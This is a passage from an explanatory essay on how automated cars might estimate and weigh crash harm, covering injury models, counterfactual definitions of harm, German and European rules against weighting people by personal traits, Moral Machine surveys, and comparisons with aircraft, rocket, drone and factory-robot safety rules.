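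If the van weren't there, the planner's choice between A and B would change at $H = 0.1125$. We can't tell from the data whether the cyclist's $H$ is above or below that value. An engineer who updated the curve could send the car into the oncoming lane without intending to change how it treats oncoming drivers. This is a better argument for Gerdes's rule than the claim that harm is unknowable. When two options are this close, the calculation mostly reflects noise, and the planner might as well follow a rule that people can predict.

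Errors in estimating harm matter less when the same person bears the risk on both paths, because they partly cancel. Suppose a car can brake straight and have a 90% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h, or brake while steering and have a 40% chance of hitting the same pedestrian at 40 km/h. The risk of serious injury is 0.149 for the first and 0.132 for the second, so the car should steer. If the pedestrian is 80, the risks rise to about 0.33 and 0.24, so steering is still better. It is also slightly better if the pedestrian is 20, so the car doesn't need to know the person's age to make this choice.

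The machine's choice depends on how its designers define harm. If only deaths count, braking becomes the better choice. Steering then carries about 50% more risk, because the chance of dying rises much faster with speed than the chance of serious injury. The Munich planner puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so it would steer. There is no agreed standard for defining harm. Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) notes that life-changing injury has no common definition, and that most studies of safe speeds settle for a 10% risk of a grade 3 injury or worse.

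### The time it takes

The weakest argument against harm estimates is that they take too long to compute. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method that combines collision probability with severity. The method covers each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles. For every pair of circles that could touch, such as those at the front of one car and the middle of another, the designers supply a separate severity formula. The method then averages severity over the uncertainty in the other vehicle's position, heading and speed.

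With three circles per vehicle, one estimate took 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop. Calculating the probability alone took 0.42 milliseconds, so adding severity increased the time by about 2%. The method also needs 6.5 seconds of preparation, which happens before the car sets off. A planner that runs ten times a second could make about 230 estimates per cycle if it made them one after another. Checking one path against one road user at 20 moments takes 20 estimates, so 230 would cover only about 11 such checks. But the estimates don't depend on each other, so a robotaxi's computer can make many at once.

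What the method calculates so quickly is less impressive. Its example uses energy as the measure of severity, with weights that the researchers set by hand. They multiply a collision between a front and a side by 20, one between two fronts by 5 and most others by 1. For a head-on crash the energy term is

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{2(m_1 + m_2)}\,(v_1^2 + v_2^2)$$

and for a rear-end crash it uses $v_1^2 - v_2^2$ instead. The energy available to crush the cars and hurt the people inside actually depends on the square of the closing speed, $(v_1 + v_2)^2$ or $(v_1 - v_2)^2$. In the paper's test, one car travels at 15 m/s and the other at 5. The closing speed is 20 m/s head-on and 10 m/s from behind, so the head-on crash has four times the energy. The formula makes it only 1.25 times as severe before weighting.

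The mass term causes a worse problem for people outside a vehicle. The term, $m_1m_2/(m_1+m_2)$, is 750 kg for two 1,500 kg cars but 85 kg for one of those cars and a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. Without a weighting factor to correct for this, the planner would treat hitting the cyclist as about a ninth as severe as hitting a stationary car at the same speed. The cyclist's low mass reduces the collision energy, but the cyclist is the one who gets hurt. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested only collisions between cars of equal mass, and say designers can substitute better severity models. An injury curve would be an obvious choice, although it might take longer to calculate.

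### Learning from automated cars' own crashes

Human drivers caused most of the crashes used to derive these curves. That isn't a serious objection to applying them to automated cars, because at a given speed and vehicle shape, a pedestrian's bones break in the same way whether or not a person is driving. It would still be useful to check the predictions against crashes involving automated cars.

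In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (September 2026), Li, Ren and colleagues tried to predict injuries from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. After removing duplicates and incomplete records, they had 1,477 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. Nobody was hurt in 1,336, 109 caused minor injuries and 32 caused anything worse. They generated artificial examples of the rarer outcomes, used other models to screen out the implausible ones and trained a classifier on the rest. They tested it on the 30% of real crashes they had held back, and repeated this with five random splits.

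The best version of the classifier was right 87% of the time, but always answering "no injury" would have been right 90% of the time. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the three outcomes. The classifier scored 0.38 on this measure, while always answering "no injury" would score 0.33. The classifier found about 18% of the minor injuries and none of the moderate or worse ones, of which each test set would have had only about ten.

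This poor result is weak evidence about whether a planner could estimate harm, because the 14 inputs included the month, the weather and the posted speed limit but not the speed at impact, which is the main input to every injury curve. In more than half of the crashes, the automated car was stopped or parked, so the harm depended heavily on how fast the other road user was going. The study is better evidence that a company can't yet build a harm model from automated cars' crashes alone. It would need the larger record of crashes involving human drivers, or crash reports that include impact speed. Even with these inputs, the classifier detected that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist was much more likely to cause a minor injury, at 39% against an average of 14%.

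### What counts as harm

An injury curve predicts how badly someone will be hurt. In ordinary speech, harming someone also means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most planners that minimise injury don't represent this difference.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so an algorithm that considers only outcomes can't choose between them. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the people whom treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without it.

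Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. If a person ends up with outcome $y$ after action $a$ in circumstances $x$, the harm is

$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

$U$ measures how well off the person is, and $y^*$ is an outcome they might have had under the default. The maximum keeps cases where the action helped someone from cancelling cases where it hurt someone. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has 0.1 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so the difference in harm doesn't appear in the outcome statistics.

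The sum requires a causal model, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that algorithms that can't reason about what would have happened otherwise will choose harmful policies after certain changes in their circumstances. In the example, if treatment 2's recovery rate rose to 81%, an algorithm that maximises recovery would switch to it and start killing people who would have lived. To prevent this, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from the objective, where $\lambda$ sets how much worse it is to harm someone than to fail to help them.

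Their definition covers one person at a time, but a designer could apply it to everyone in the running example and add up the results. Take braking as the default and 0.13 as the harm to the cyclist. Steering into the oncoming lane then has a total risk 0.014 lower than braking. But its 0.09 of risk falls on two people whom braking would have left unhurt, so all of it is counterfactual harm. A $\lambda$ of about 0.16 is enough to make the car brake. If the van is there, the car still steers into it unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.6. Any $\lambda$ between those values would meet Gerdes's objection to endangering the oncoming driver, without making the car hit a cyclist to avoid damaging the van.

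Whether braking counts as harm then depends heavily on the choice of default. Braking harms nobody if the default is braking in lane from 50 km/h, but it harms the cyclist if the default is a car that approached the vans at 46 km/h and could have stopped. The second comparison seems fairer to the cyclist, but approaching at 46 km/h is no longer possible by the time the planner is choosing between A, B and C.

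In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern define harm relative to a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes them, under a formal definition of causation, to end up below that level. They justify this approach partly with a case in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. The refugees would have died anyway, so simply comparing the bombing with inaction shows no harm, though the drone plainly killed them. Richens and colleagues agree that such cases need a fuller causal analysis and give a version of their measure that depends on how the outcome came about.

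Beckers and colleagues also describe a car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway and steers into the safety fence, injuring its occupant, Bob. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him much more, but Bob says he could have driven around it if the car had alerted him. Their follow-up paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm by subtracting the actual outcome from the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. Suppose that being unhurt scores 1 and is the default, hitting the fence scores 0.7 and hitting the vehicle scores 0.2. Compared with doing nothing, the car did Bob no harm, because 0.2 is less than 0.7. If driving around the vehicle was a real alternative, the harm was $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. The dispute is then about whether Bob could have driven around the vehicle. He would have had 10 seconds to respond to an alert, but the car was 8 seconds from the collision.

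### Systems with no written harm term

A network that turns camera images into a path may contain no harm estimate that an engineer can read. It may still act as though it had one, for example by slowing down more for a child than for a bin. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adapts the causal definition to this situation by calculating a decision's expected harm from the system's own internal model of the world. This helps engineers work out what the system predicted. But a system with a bad model can injure someone while predicting no harm, much as Uber's software did when it predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path. Outside tests therefore have to check whether the model recognises danger.

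Researchers at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark for robots (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). They used hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to generate situations in which a robot could do something undesirable, then compared models' judgements with people's. They also gave the models written rules of behaviour, which they called constitutions. The highest agreement, 84.3%, came with rules that software had generated and revised from the data. Agreement was lower with rules written by people and with no rules.

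Newer models would probably score higher, but an agreement rate, like a flat penalty for collisions, counts every mistake equally, however serious. A planner also needs to do more than recognise that a pedestrian is in danger. A test for driving models could show the same pedestrian in the same place with the car arriving at 20 mph and then at 35 mph, and check whether the model gives up more comfort and time to avoid the 35 mph collision, which is about 19 times as likely to kill.

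## Whether the system may tell people apart

Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two pedestrians, aged 30 and 80, at 40 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, their chances of serious injury are 25% and 59%, so a planner that took age into account and minimized the chance of serious injury would hit the 30-year-old. Cases like this make people distrust harm models, because a car that estimates injury seems bound to rank people.

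A system that models harm doesn't have to tell people apart, because the model uses only the inputs its designers give it. If they leave out age, as the Munich researchers did, two pedestrians who differ only in age get the same score. But the planner may still treat someone on foot differently from someone in a car, five people differently from one, or its own passenger differently from a stranger. Legislators have accepted some of these distinctions and rejected others.

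Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. A former constitutional court judge chaired the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Three of the 20 rules in its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), directly address who gets hurt when a car can't avoid a collision.

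Rule 7 makes the easiest distinction, which is between people and everything else. The car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. In the running example, this supports steering into the empty van. The commission saw possible exceptions, such as a crash that makes a tanker spill its oil or cuts off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and because it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

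### Age, sex and health

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, when a crash is unavoidable. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving made this binding. Under the act, when a car can't avoid endangering one life or another, its accident-avoidance system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The European Commission's 2022 regulation has almost the same rule, that the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The March 2026 amendment left this rule in force.

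Human dignity is the usual reason for such a ban, but there is also a practical one. Personal characteristics can support opposite rankings. A planner that minimises serious injuries hits the 30-year-old. Now suppose that the 30-year-old has 50 years left to live and the 80-year-old has nine, and that the planner multiplies each person's risk by those years. The scores are then

$$0.25 \times 50 = 12.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.59 \times 9 = 5.3$$

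and the planner hits the 80-year-old. The injury curve is the same in both cases. Someone has to decide whether harm means injuries or lost years, and crash data can't settle that.

Ignoring age does lead to more injuries. A car that chooses between these two pedestrians at random causes a serious injury 42% of the time, while one that always hits the 30-year-old does so 25% of the time. But this difference arises only when the car can tell the ages apart and the two paths are otherwise about equally bad. That is a small increase in injuries to accept for a rule that keeps cars from sorting people by age.

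The bans apply only once a car can't avoid putting someone's life at risk, so they don't stop it from being more careful around some people than others before then. The law sometimes requires such care. Germany's 2022 decree on autonomous vehicles (published in German on Gesetze im Internet, the government's law site) requires cars to recognise and follow special speed rules in places such as the road outside a school. Slowing down for children delays the passengers by a few seconds and puts nobody else in danger. Steering towards an adult to spare a child is different because it endangers the adult.

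The boundary is less clear in the European regulation. Under a separate point, the vulnerability of road users "should be taken into account" when the car avoids a collision or makes one less severe. The regulation lists wheelchair users, along with pedestrians and cyclists, among the road users the car has to detect. Needing a wheelchair makes someone more vulnerable in traffic, but it is also part of their physical constitution, which Germany's commission counted as a personal feature. The regulation defines neither vulnerability nor personal characteristics. The most sensible reading is that the car may give a wheelchair user more room, but may not count that person's life as worth more or less than another pedestrian's.

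A ban on weighting doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose the software fails to detect 1% of adults and 5% of children. A child would then be five times as likely as an adult to face a car that doesn't brake, even though the code never mentions age. The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking show how such a difference could arise. The manufacturer has to specify the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a crawling toddler is smaller than that, the toddler is at a disadvantage that a rule about weights wouldn't reveal. To find it, an authority would have to test detection separately for people of different sizes.

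### What surveys can justify

The Moral Machine was a website that collected public opinion on these distinctions. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and chose between two outcomes, each of which killed somebody. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports the results, based on about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

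The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When either a young or an old character had to die, respondents spared the young one roughly three times in four, about 49 percentage points more often than the old one. They also tended to spare people of higher social status. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was much weaker.

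The answers about age and status conflict with German and European law. But the website didn't let anyone answer that age and status should make no difference. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) and found that people overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat lives equally and ignore gender, age and status.

Both results could be true. Suppose everyone thinks a car should ignore age, but three people in four lean towards saving the child when forced to choose. A forced choice would then show a strong preference for the young, even though nobody wants cars to act on it. Collecting 40 million answers doesn't fix this, because the problem is the question. The sample also wasn't representative, since people found the site for themselves and many were young, educated men.

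Respondents also knew who would die in each scenario. A real planner has only probabilities, and someone who would sacrifice one person to save five for certain might not do so for a 30% chance of saving them.

Surveys are still useful for predicting whether the public will accept a policy, and they can bring up considerations that lawyers and engineers have overlooked. But a majority's preference for sparing people of high status gives a poorer person no reason to accept the extra risk. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an independent expert group for the European Union declined to give a solution for every dilemma and wanted the public to help work them out. That requires people to hear one another's reasons, which they can't do on a website of forced choices.

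### Passengers and everyone else

A few days after Germany's ethics commission first met, the magazine Car and Driver published an interview with Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, quotes the advice that caused controversy: "Save the one in the car." Von Hugo reasoned that a car has the most control over what happens to its own passengers. It could sacrifice them to protect people outside, but what happened to those people next would be uncertain.

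Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes, quickly said that the magazine had misquoted its manager. In a statement reprinted in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, it said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that German law doesn't allow a decision in favour of one person and against another.

Even as quoted, von Hugo's reason concerns probability, not whose life matters more. Suppose a car has a 90% chance of saving its one passenger or a 60% chance of saving one pedestrian. A planner that gives both lives equal weight already protects the passenger. If there are two pedestrians, protecting them saves 1.2 lives on average and protecting the passenger saves 0.9, so the same planner protects the pedestrians. Giving passengers extra priority because they are more likely to be saved would count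 the same uncertainty twice.

The 2022 decree requires the car to avoid collisions where it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone outside. If the only way to protect the occupants' lives is to endanger the lives of people outside, the car may not rank those people's protection below that of its occupants. Some lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule". The government's explanation of the draft, sent to the Bundesrat, parliament's upper house, describes the annexes as technical and organisational requirements. The European regulation has a similar provision, under which the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside.

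Both provisions stop a manufacturer from putting passengers first, but still allow it to put them last. It could give everyone equal weight, or follow Kauppinen and place more of the risk on the person who chose to use the car.

The ethics commission was uneasy about that second option. It imagined a car on a mountain road that detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. A human driver could choose to accept death. But if a programmer makes that choice in advance, the commission argued, the person in the car no longer governs their own life, even if the programmer chose well. So it refused to impose a duty on car users to sacrifice themselves. It also held that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice those who don't. Drivers clearly take part in creating those risks and pedestrians on the pavement clearly don't, but cyclists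 are harder to place because they take part in traffic while bringing little danger to it.

A regulator could check for favouritism by working out the weight that a car's choices imply. In the running example, braking leaves the cyclist with a risk of 0.090. Steering into the van leaves the cyclist with 0.004 and the car's occupant with 0.020. If a planner brakes purely to protect its occupant, the weight $w$ that it gives the occupant's harm must satisfy

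$$0.004 + 0.020w > 0.090, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > 4.3$$

The planner would be counting harm to the passenger more than four times as heavily as harm to the cyclist. The selfish planner in the Munich tests gave no weight to harm to people outside the car. A car that follows the duty-of-care rule would also brake here, but without favouring anyone, so the regulator would need to know both what the car chose and why.

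A flat penalty for every collision can also favor passengers, because it weights deaths in vehicles more heavily than pedestrian deaths. An authority would have to estimate injuries to find out whether a planner does this.

British law is less specific so far. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make roads safer overall. Neither aim rules out a car that protects its passengers somewhat at the expense of pedestrians, so any rule against this would have to be in the principles.

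### Five people or one

Germany's ethics commission was more divided over weighing the number of victims than over any other distinction. Rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but the next sentence allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The ban follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court on a law about hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice the innocent people on board to save others on the ground, because that would treat them as mere instruments.

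The commission noted, in favour of reducing the number of victims, that a programmer doesn't know who will be in the crash. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in everyone's interest before any crash, including that of the person it kills. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for all but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. A member of the commission used the same point in an interview with Just Auto to distinguish cars from the hijacked plane, whose passengers are real people we can identify.

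Suppose six colleagues walk to lunch, five together and one, chosen at random, alone. A car that can't stop is heading for the five and could steer into the one. Before they know who will walk alone, each has a five-in-six chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one-in-six chance if it steers, so all six have good reason to want it to steer.

The argument depends on chance deciding who walks alone. If one colleague walks alone on a fraction $f$ of days, their risk is $1 - f$ when the car stays on course and $f$ when it steers. Anyone who is alone more than half the time does worse under the rule that saves more lives. For someone who always walks alone, the rule turns complete safety into certain death, so the comparison with vaccination fails. Real people also differ in how often they are alone in traffic, as someone who cycles to work does from someone who takes the bus. The commission's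 condition, an equal reduction in risk for every road user, is therefore very hard to meet. A weaker, more realistic condition is that everyone ends up safer than they were among human drivers, even if some gain less than others.

The commission didn't think even its own version justified sacrificing one person to save several. It called every killing by an automated vehicle wrong. But it said a different decision might be right when several lives are already in immediate danger and all that matters is saving as many as possible. The members couldn't agree on this and recommended further study.

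That exception makes sense in some cases. Suppose a car is sliding towards three people and has only enough grip to miss two. The third is no worse off, so saving the two doesn't offset one victim against another. Gerdes's duty-of-care rule would also allow it. But if missing the two means hitting the third at a higher speed, the original disagreement still applies.

Rule 8 gives a reason not to settle such cases in code. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court judges that afterwards from the particular circumstances, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn such a judgement into a general instruction. German lawyers have discussed similar cases since at least 1915, when Josef Kohler argued that the law should certainly not punish a driver who can't stop and steers into one person instead of another. Whether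 to punish a driver is a separate question from what to tell a manufacturer to build.

#### What the 2021 act left open

The act adopts some of the commission's rules. It requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm, to give human life the highest priority, and to ignore personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering somebody's life. It leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims and the rule against sacrificing uninvolved people, and it doesn't require the system to save the greater number.

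In its reasons for the bill, published by the Bundestag, the government argued that any attempt to assess particular dilemmas in advance would leave gaps. It preferred a general framework for programmers and cited the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. It did not say there whether a car may compare the number of people at risk. The law firm guide CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* reasonably concludes that the law "does not explicitly prohibit" quantitative assessments. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its car complies whether or not it is built to steer away from five people and towards one, although a court might still read the constitution as forbidding that manoeuvre.

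There is a good legal argument that parliaments should not leave this gap. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable measures to protect life. If the law forbids cars to count people, the state lets larger groups die when it could have saved them, but if the law requires counting, the state shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller groups. A law with no rule on numbers leaves the decision to companies that have no authority to make it. Choosing at random isn't neutral either, because between five people and one, a coin toss results in three deaths on average, while saving the larger group results in one.

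The same argument is a reason to doubt the comparison with the hijacked plane. Shooting down an airliner kills everyone on board, but a car that changes course only alters the chances of a collision and of surviving it. In 2002 Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre where terrorists were holding hostages, and many hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of the gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. On this view, the Convention neither forbids nor requires a rule that protects the larger group, so each legislature has to decide whether to adopt one and justify its choice.

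The argument for having a legislature decide is convincing. The theatre example gives much weaker support for what the legislature should decide, because the forces used the gas to rescue the same people it endangered, while a lone pedestrian gains nothing when a car turns toward them to avoid five others.

Probabilities also make a simple headcount a poor rule. Suppose staying on course gives each of five people a 10% chance of dying, while steering gives one other person a 45% chance. Steering lowers the expected number of deaths only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.45, but gives a person who was safe a nearly even chance of dying. A cap on the risk to any one person would prevent this, but the law would have to state the cap as a number, because software can't apply a word such as "reasonable" until somebody defines it numerically.

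### The motorcyclist with the helmet

Vulnerability seems to be the least controversial basis for telling people apart. Google's engineers, the European regulation, and Gerdes and Thornton all call for cars to take particular care around pedestrians and cyclists. But weighting by vulnerability can go wrong, as Goodall's case of the two motorcyclists shows. Patrick Lin uses that case to object to crash software that chooses targets.

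If a rider with a helmet would suffer a harm of 0.3 and a rider without one would suffer 0.5, a planner that minimises harm hits the rider with the helmet. The ban on using personal characteristics may not prevent this, because a helmet is equipment. The instruction to consider vulnerability could make this outcome more likely, since the rider without a helmet is more vulnerable.

Lin makes two complaints, that this is unfair and that it discourages people from protecting themselves. The second is weaker than it sounds. Let $p$ be a rider's chance of an ordinary crash in a year, and $d$ the chance of being one of the two riders in such a dilemma. Assume that nearly everyone else wears a helmet, which is the worst case for the incentive. A rider with a helmet is then the victim in half the dilemmas, and a rider without one is never the victim. Wearing a helmet is the worse choice only if

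$$0.3\left(p + \frac{d}{2}\right) > 0.5\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d > \tfrac{4}{3}\,p$$

These dilemmas would have to be a third more common than all other crashes combined, and nobody in this debate thinks they are. But the unfairness remains even if it rarely happens.

A car that spares pedestrians at the expense of people in cars may be making the same mistake. Those people have seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, and some of them paid extra for a safer model. They will be hurt less than the pedestrian would have been, but that is equally true of the rider with the helmet, so it can't be what separates the two cases.

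A better reply is that a helmet protects its wearer without endangering anyone, whereas a car protects the people inside partly by being heavy, which makes it dangerous to everyone else. When a 2,000 kg car hits a 1,000 kg car head-on, the lighter one undergoes two-thirds of the combined change in speed, so part of the heavier car's protection comes from shifting risk to the people in the lighter one. It is fair to ask people who bring that mass onto the road to bear somewhat more of the risk.

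People also change roles. Most drivers cross a street on foot at some point in the day, and a rule that favours pedestrians benefits them when they do. Riders who always wear helmets would be worse off every time under a rule that disfavours helmeted riders. The incentives also differ, since few people would object if walking became slightly safer compared with driving.

These replies justify weighting by broad type of road user, but not by everything that affects survival. The good seat belts and strong passenger compartment in Lin's Volvo protect its occupants without endangering anyone else, so they are much more like a helmet than like extra weight. A harm model can avoid the problem by using the average for each type, such as pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or car occupant, and leaving out helmets, makes of car and safety ratings. In the dilemma above, both riders would then score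 the same and the car might as well choose at random, which raises the average harm from 0.3 to 0.4. Most people would probably accept that increase to keep a car from choosing to hit a rider because of the helmet.

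## Whether the harm model belongs on board or in the design process

A designer who assumes the same average harm for every cyclist has done much of the calculation before the car leaves the factory, and could do the rest then too. Engineers and regulators would model the injuries, and the car would carry only the resulting speed limits, minimum gaps and a short ranking of what to avoid most.

This compromise looks promising. People who want provable rules would get them, and the rules would reflect how badly collisions hurt people. Several other industries already work roughly this way, so there is some experience to check it against.

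### Aircraft

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the design of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. The designers assigned a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, which occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They assigned small penalties to alerting the pilots, reversing an earlier instruction and demanding a steeper climb or descent.

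Before take-off, a computer on the ground works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each of up to 10 million combinations of positions and velocities, it finds the instruction with the lowest expected penalty, allowing for pilots who respond late. This takes about ten minutes and produces a table of about 300 MB. Once a second in flight, the system estimates where both aircraft are and looks up the instruction in the table, without weighing the penalties again.

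Kochenderfer and colleagues do not list the number of people aboard among the costs or inputs, so an airliner with 200 passengers counts the same as a two-seater. If two aircraft choose incompatible manoeuvres at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number has to reverse, regardless of who is aboard.

A collision-only objective works in the air because a mid-air collision is likely to kill everyone on both aircraft, so a severity estimate would add little. Both crews also benefit from the same manoeuvre, and there is usually empty sky to climb into. Car collisions range from a scratched door to several deaths, and avoiding one often means swerving into somebody else's lane. ACAS X is therefore good evidence for a collision-only objective in aircraft, but much weaker evidence for one in a car that has to choose between a cyclist and a parked van.

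The small penalty on alerts addresses the aviation version of the false-braking problem. In some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. In simulation, ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS and was safer. Near collisions were 9.0% as frequent with TCAS as with no system, and 4.8% as frequent with ACAS X.

The F-16 fighter has a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain. The U.S. Air Force's *F-16 collision avoidance system could save lives* describes the goal as enhanced safety "without interfering with pilot operations or reducing aircraft performance". Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up early would get in their way. Test flights in 1998 therefore checked whether it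 disrupted missions as well as whether it prevented crashes.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16's system works from a calculated time to impact. It needs no harm model, because hitting the ground in a fast jet is nearly always fatal. Both this system and Uber's software were designed to hold back to avoid false alarms, but the F-16's system has to act while a pull-up can still work, whereas Uber's software kept holding back after it was too late to prevent the crash.

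### Rockets and drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, limits the expected number of casualties among the public. An older FAA circular, *Expected Casualty Calculations*, defines a casualty as a death or serious injury. The expected number is the average per mission over thousands of identical missions.

The earlier launch rule, FAA's *Section 417.107*, limited expected casualties to $10^{-4}$ per launch, or one per 10,000 launches. It also limited the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million per launch for each hazard. The current rule, FAA's *Safety criteria*, still requires an operator to meet a limit on expected casualties before launching. FAA's *Appendix C to Part 420* also retains the $10^{-4}$ threshold for assessing launch sites.

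The limit on individual risk can rule out a launch that the limit on total risk would allow. Suppose the only person near a rocket's path is a fisherman with a 1-in-20,000 chance of being a casualty. The launch has $5 \times 10^{-5}$ expected casualties, half the permitted total, but the fisherman's risk is 50 times the individual limit. The same combination of a low total risk and a cap on each person's risk would fix most of the problems in the Munich formula.

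A low average can also include a small chance of a disaster. A rocket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing over farmland, where debris would cause 0.05 casualties on average, has the same expected casualties ($5 \times 10^{-5}$) as a rocket with a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing over a city, where debris would cause five. But FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021) notes that society is often less tolerant of one accident with ten casualties than of ten accidents with one each. The rules therefore also use conditional expected casualties, the number expected if the failure happens, which is 0.05 for the first rocket and 5 for the second.

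An operator can guard against such disasters by demonstrating that the rocket is reliable, showing through analysis that the risk of a very harmful failure is low enough, or using a flight safety system that can end the flight. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) gives guidance on writing abort rules that meet the casualty criteria. Before launch, engineers simulate failures at successive points in the flight, work out where the debris would fall and who is there, and set limits that the rocket may not cross. Because these limits already account for the people below, the safety system only needs to check the rocket's position and velocity against the limits during flight. If the rocket crosses one, the system shuts down the engines or destroys the vehicle. On some rockets, it does this without waiting for a human command.

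This method suits a rocket unusually well because the operator plans one flight in detail and can keep ships and aircraft out of the way. If nobody is aboard and the flight is ended early, the operator loses money and a payload. A robotaxi makes thousands of different journeys among moving people, and stopping in a traffic lane can itself endanger someone.

European drone rules use a coarser calculation. Under the method in EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, the operator assigns each planned flight a ground risk class from 1 to 10. The class depends on the drone's size and maximum speed and on the population density below. These are some of the values in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*:

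| People per km² | Drone up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The class rises by one for each tenfold increase in people per square kilometre and for each step up in drone size. A 1 m drone over 3,000 people per km² gets the same class as a 3 m drone over 300. The table is therefore a harm model rounded to powers of ten. The operator uses it before the flight, and during it the drone only has to stay inside the approved area.

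### Robots that may touch people

Factories offer the most direct comparison because they use both collision avoidance and a limit on harm. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches, so it can always stop before touching them. This is close to the RSS following rule. Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people if the force and pressure of the contact stay below limits set for each part of the body.

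The limits appear in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. The pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed on 100 people until it began to hurt. The limit for each spot on the body is the third quartile, so about three-quarters of the participants had started to feel pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep injuries below grade 1 on a medical scale. The Munich planner's threshold is grade 3 on the same scale. For a forearm, the limit is 160 newtons (N) of sustained force, or twice that in a brief impact. For the face it is 65 N, with no allowance for a brief impact beyond that.

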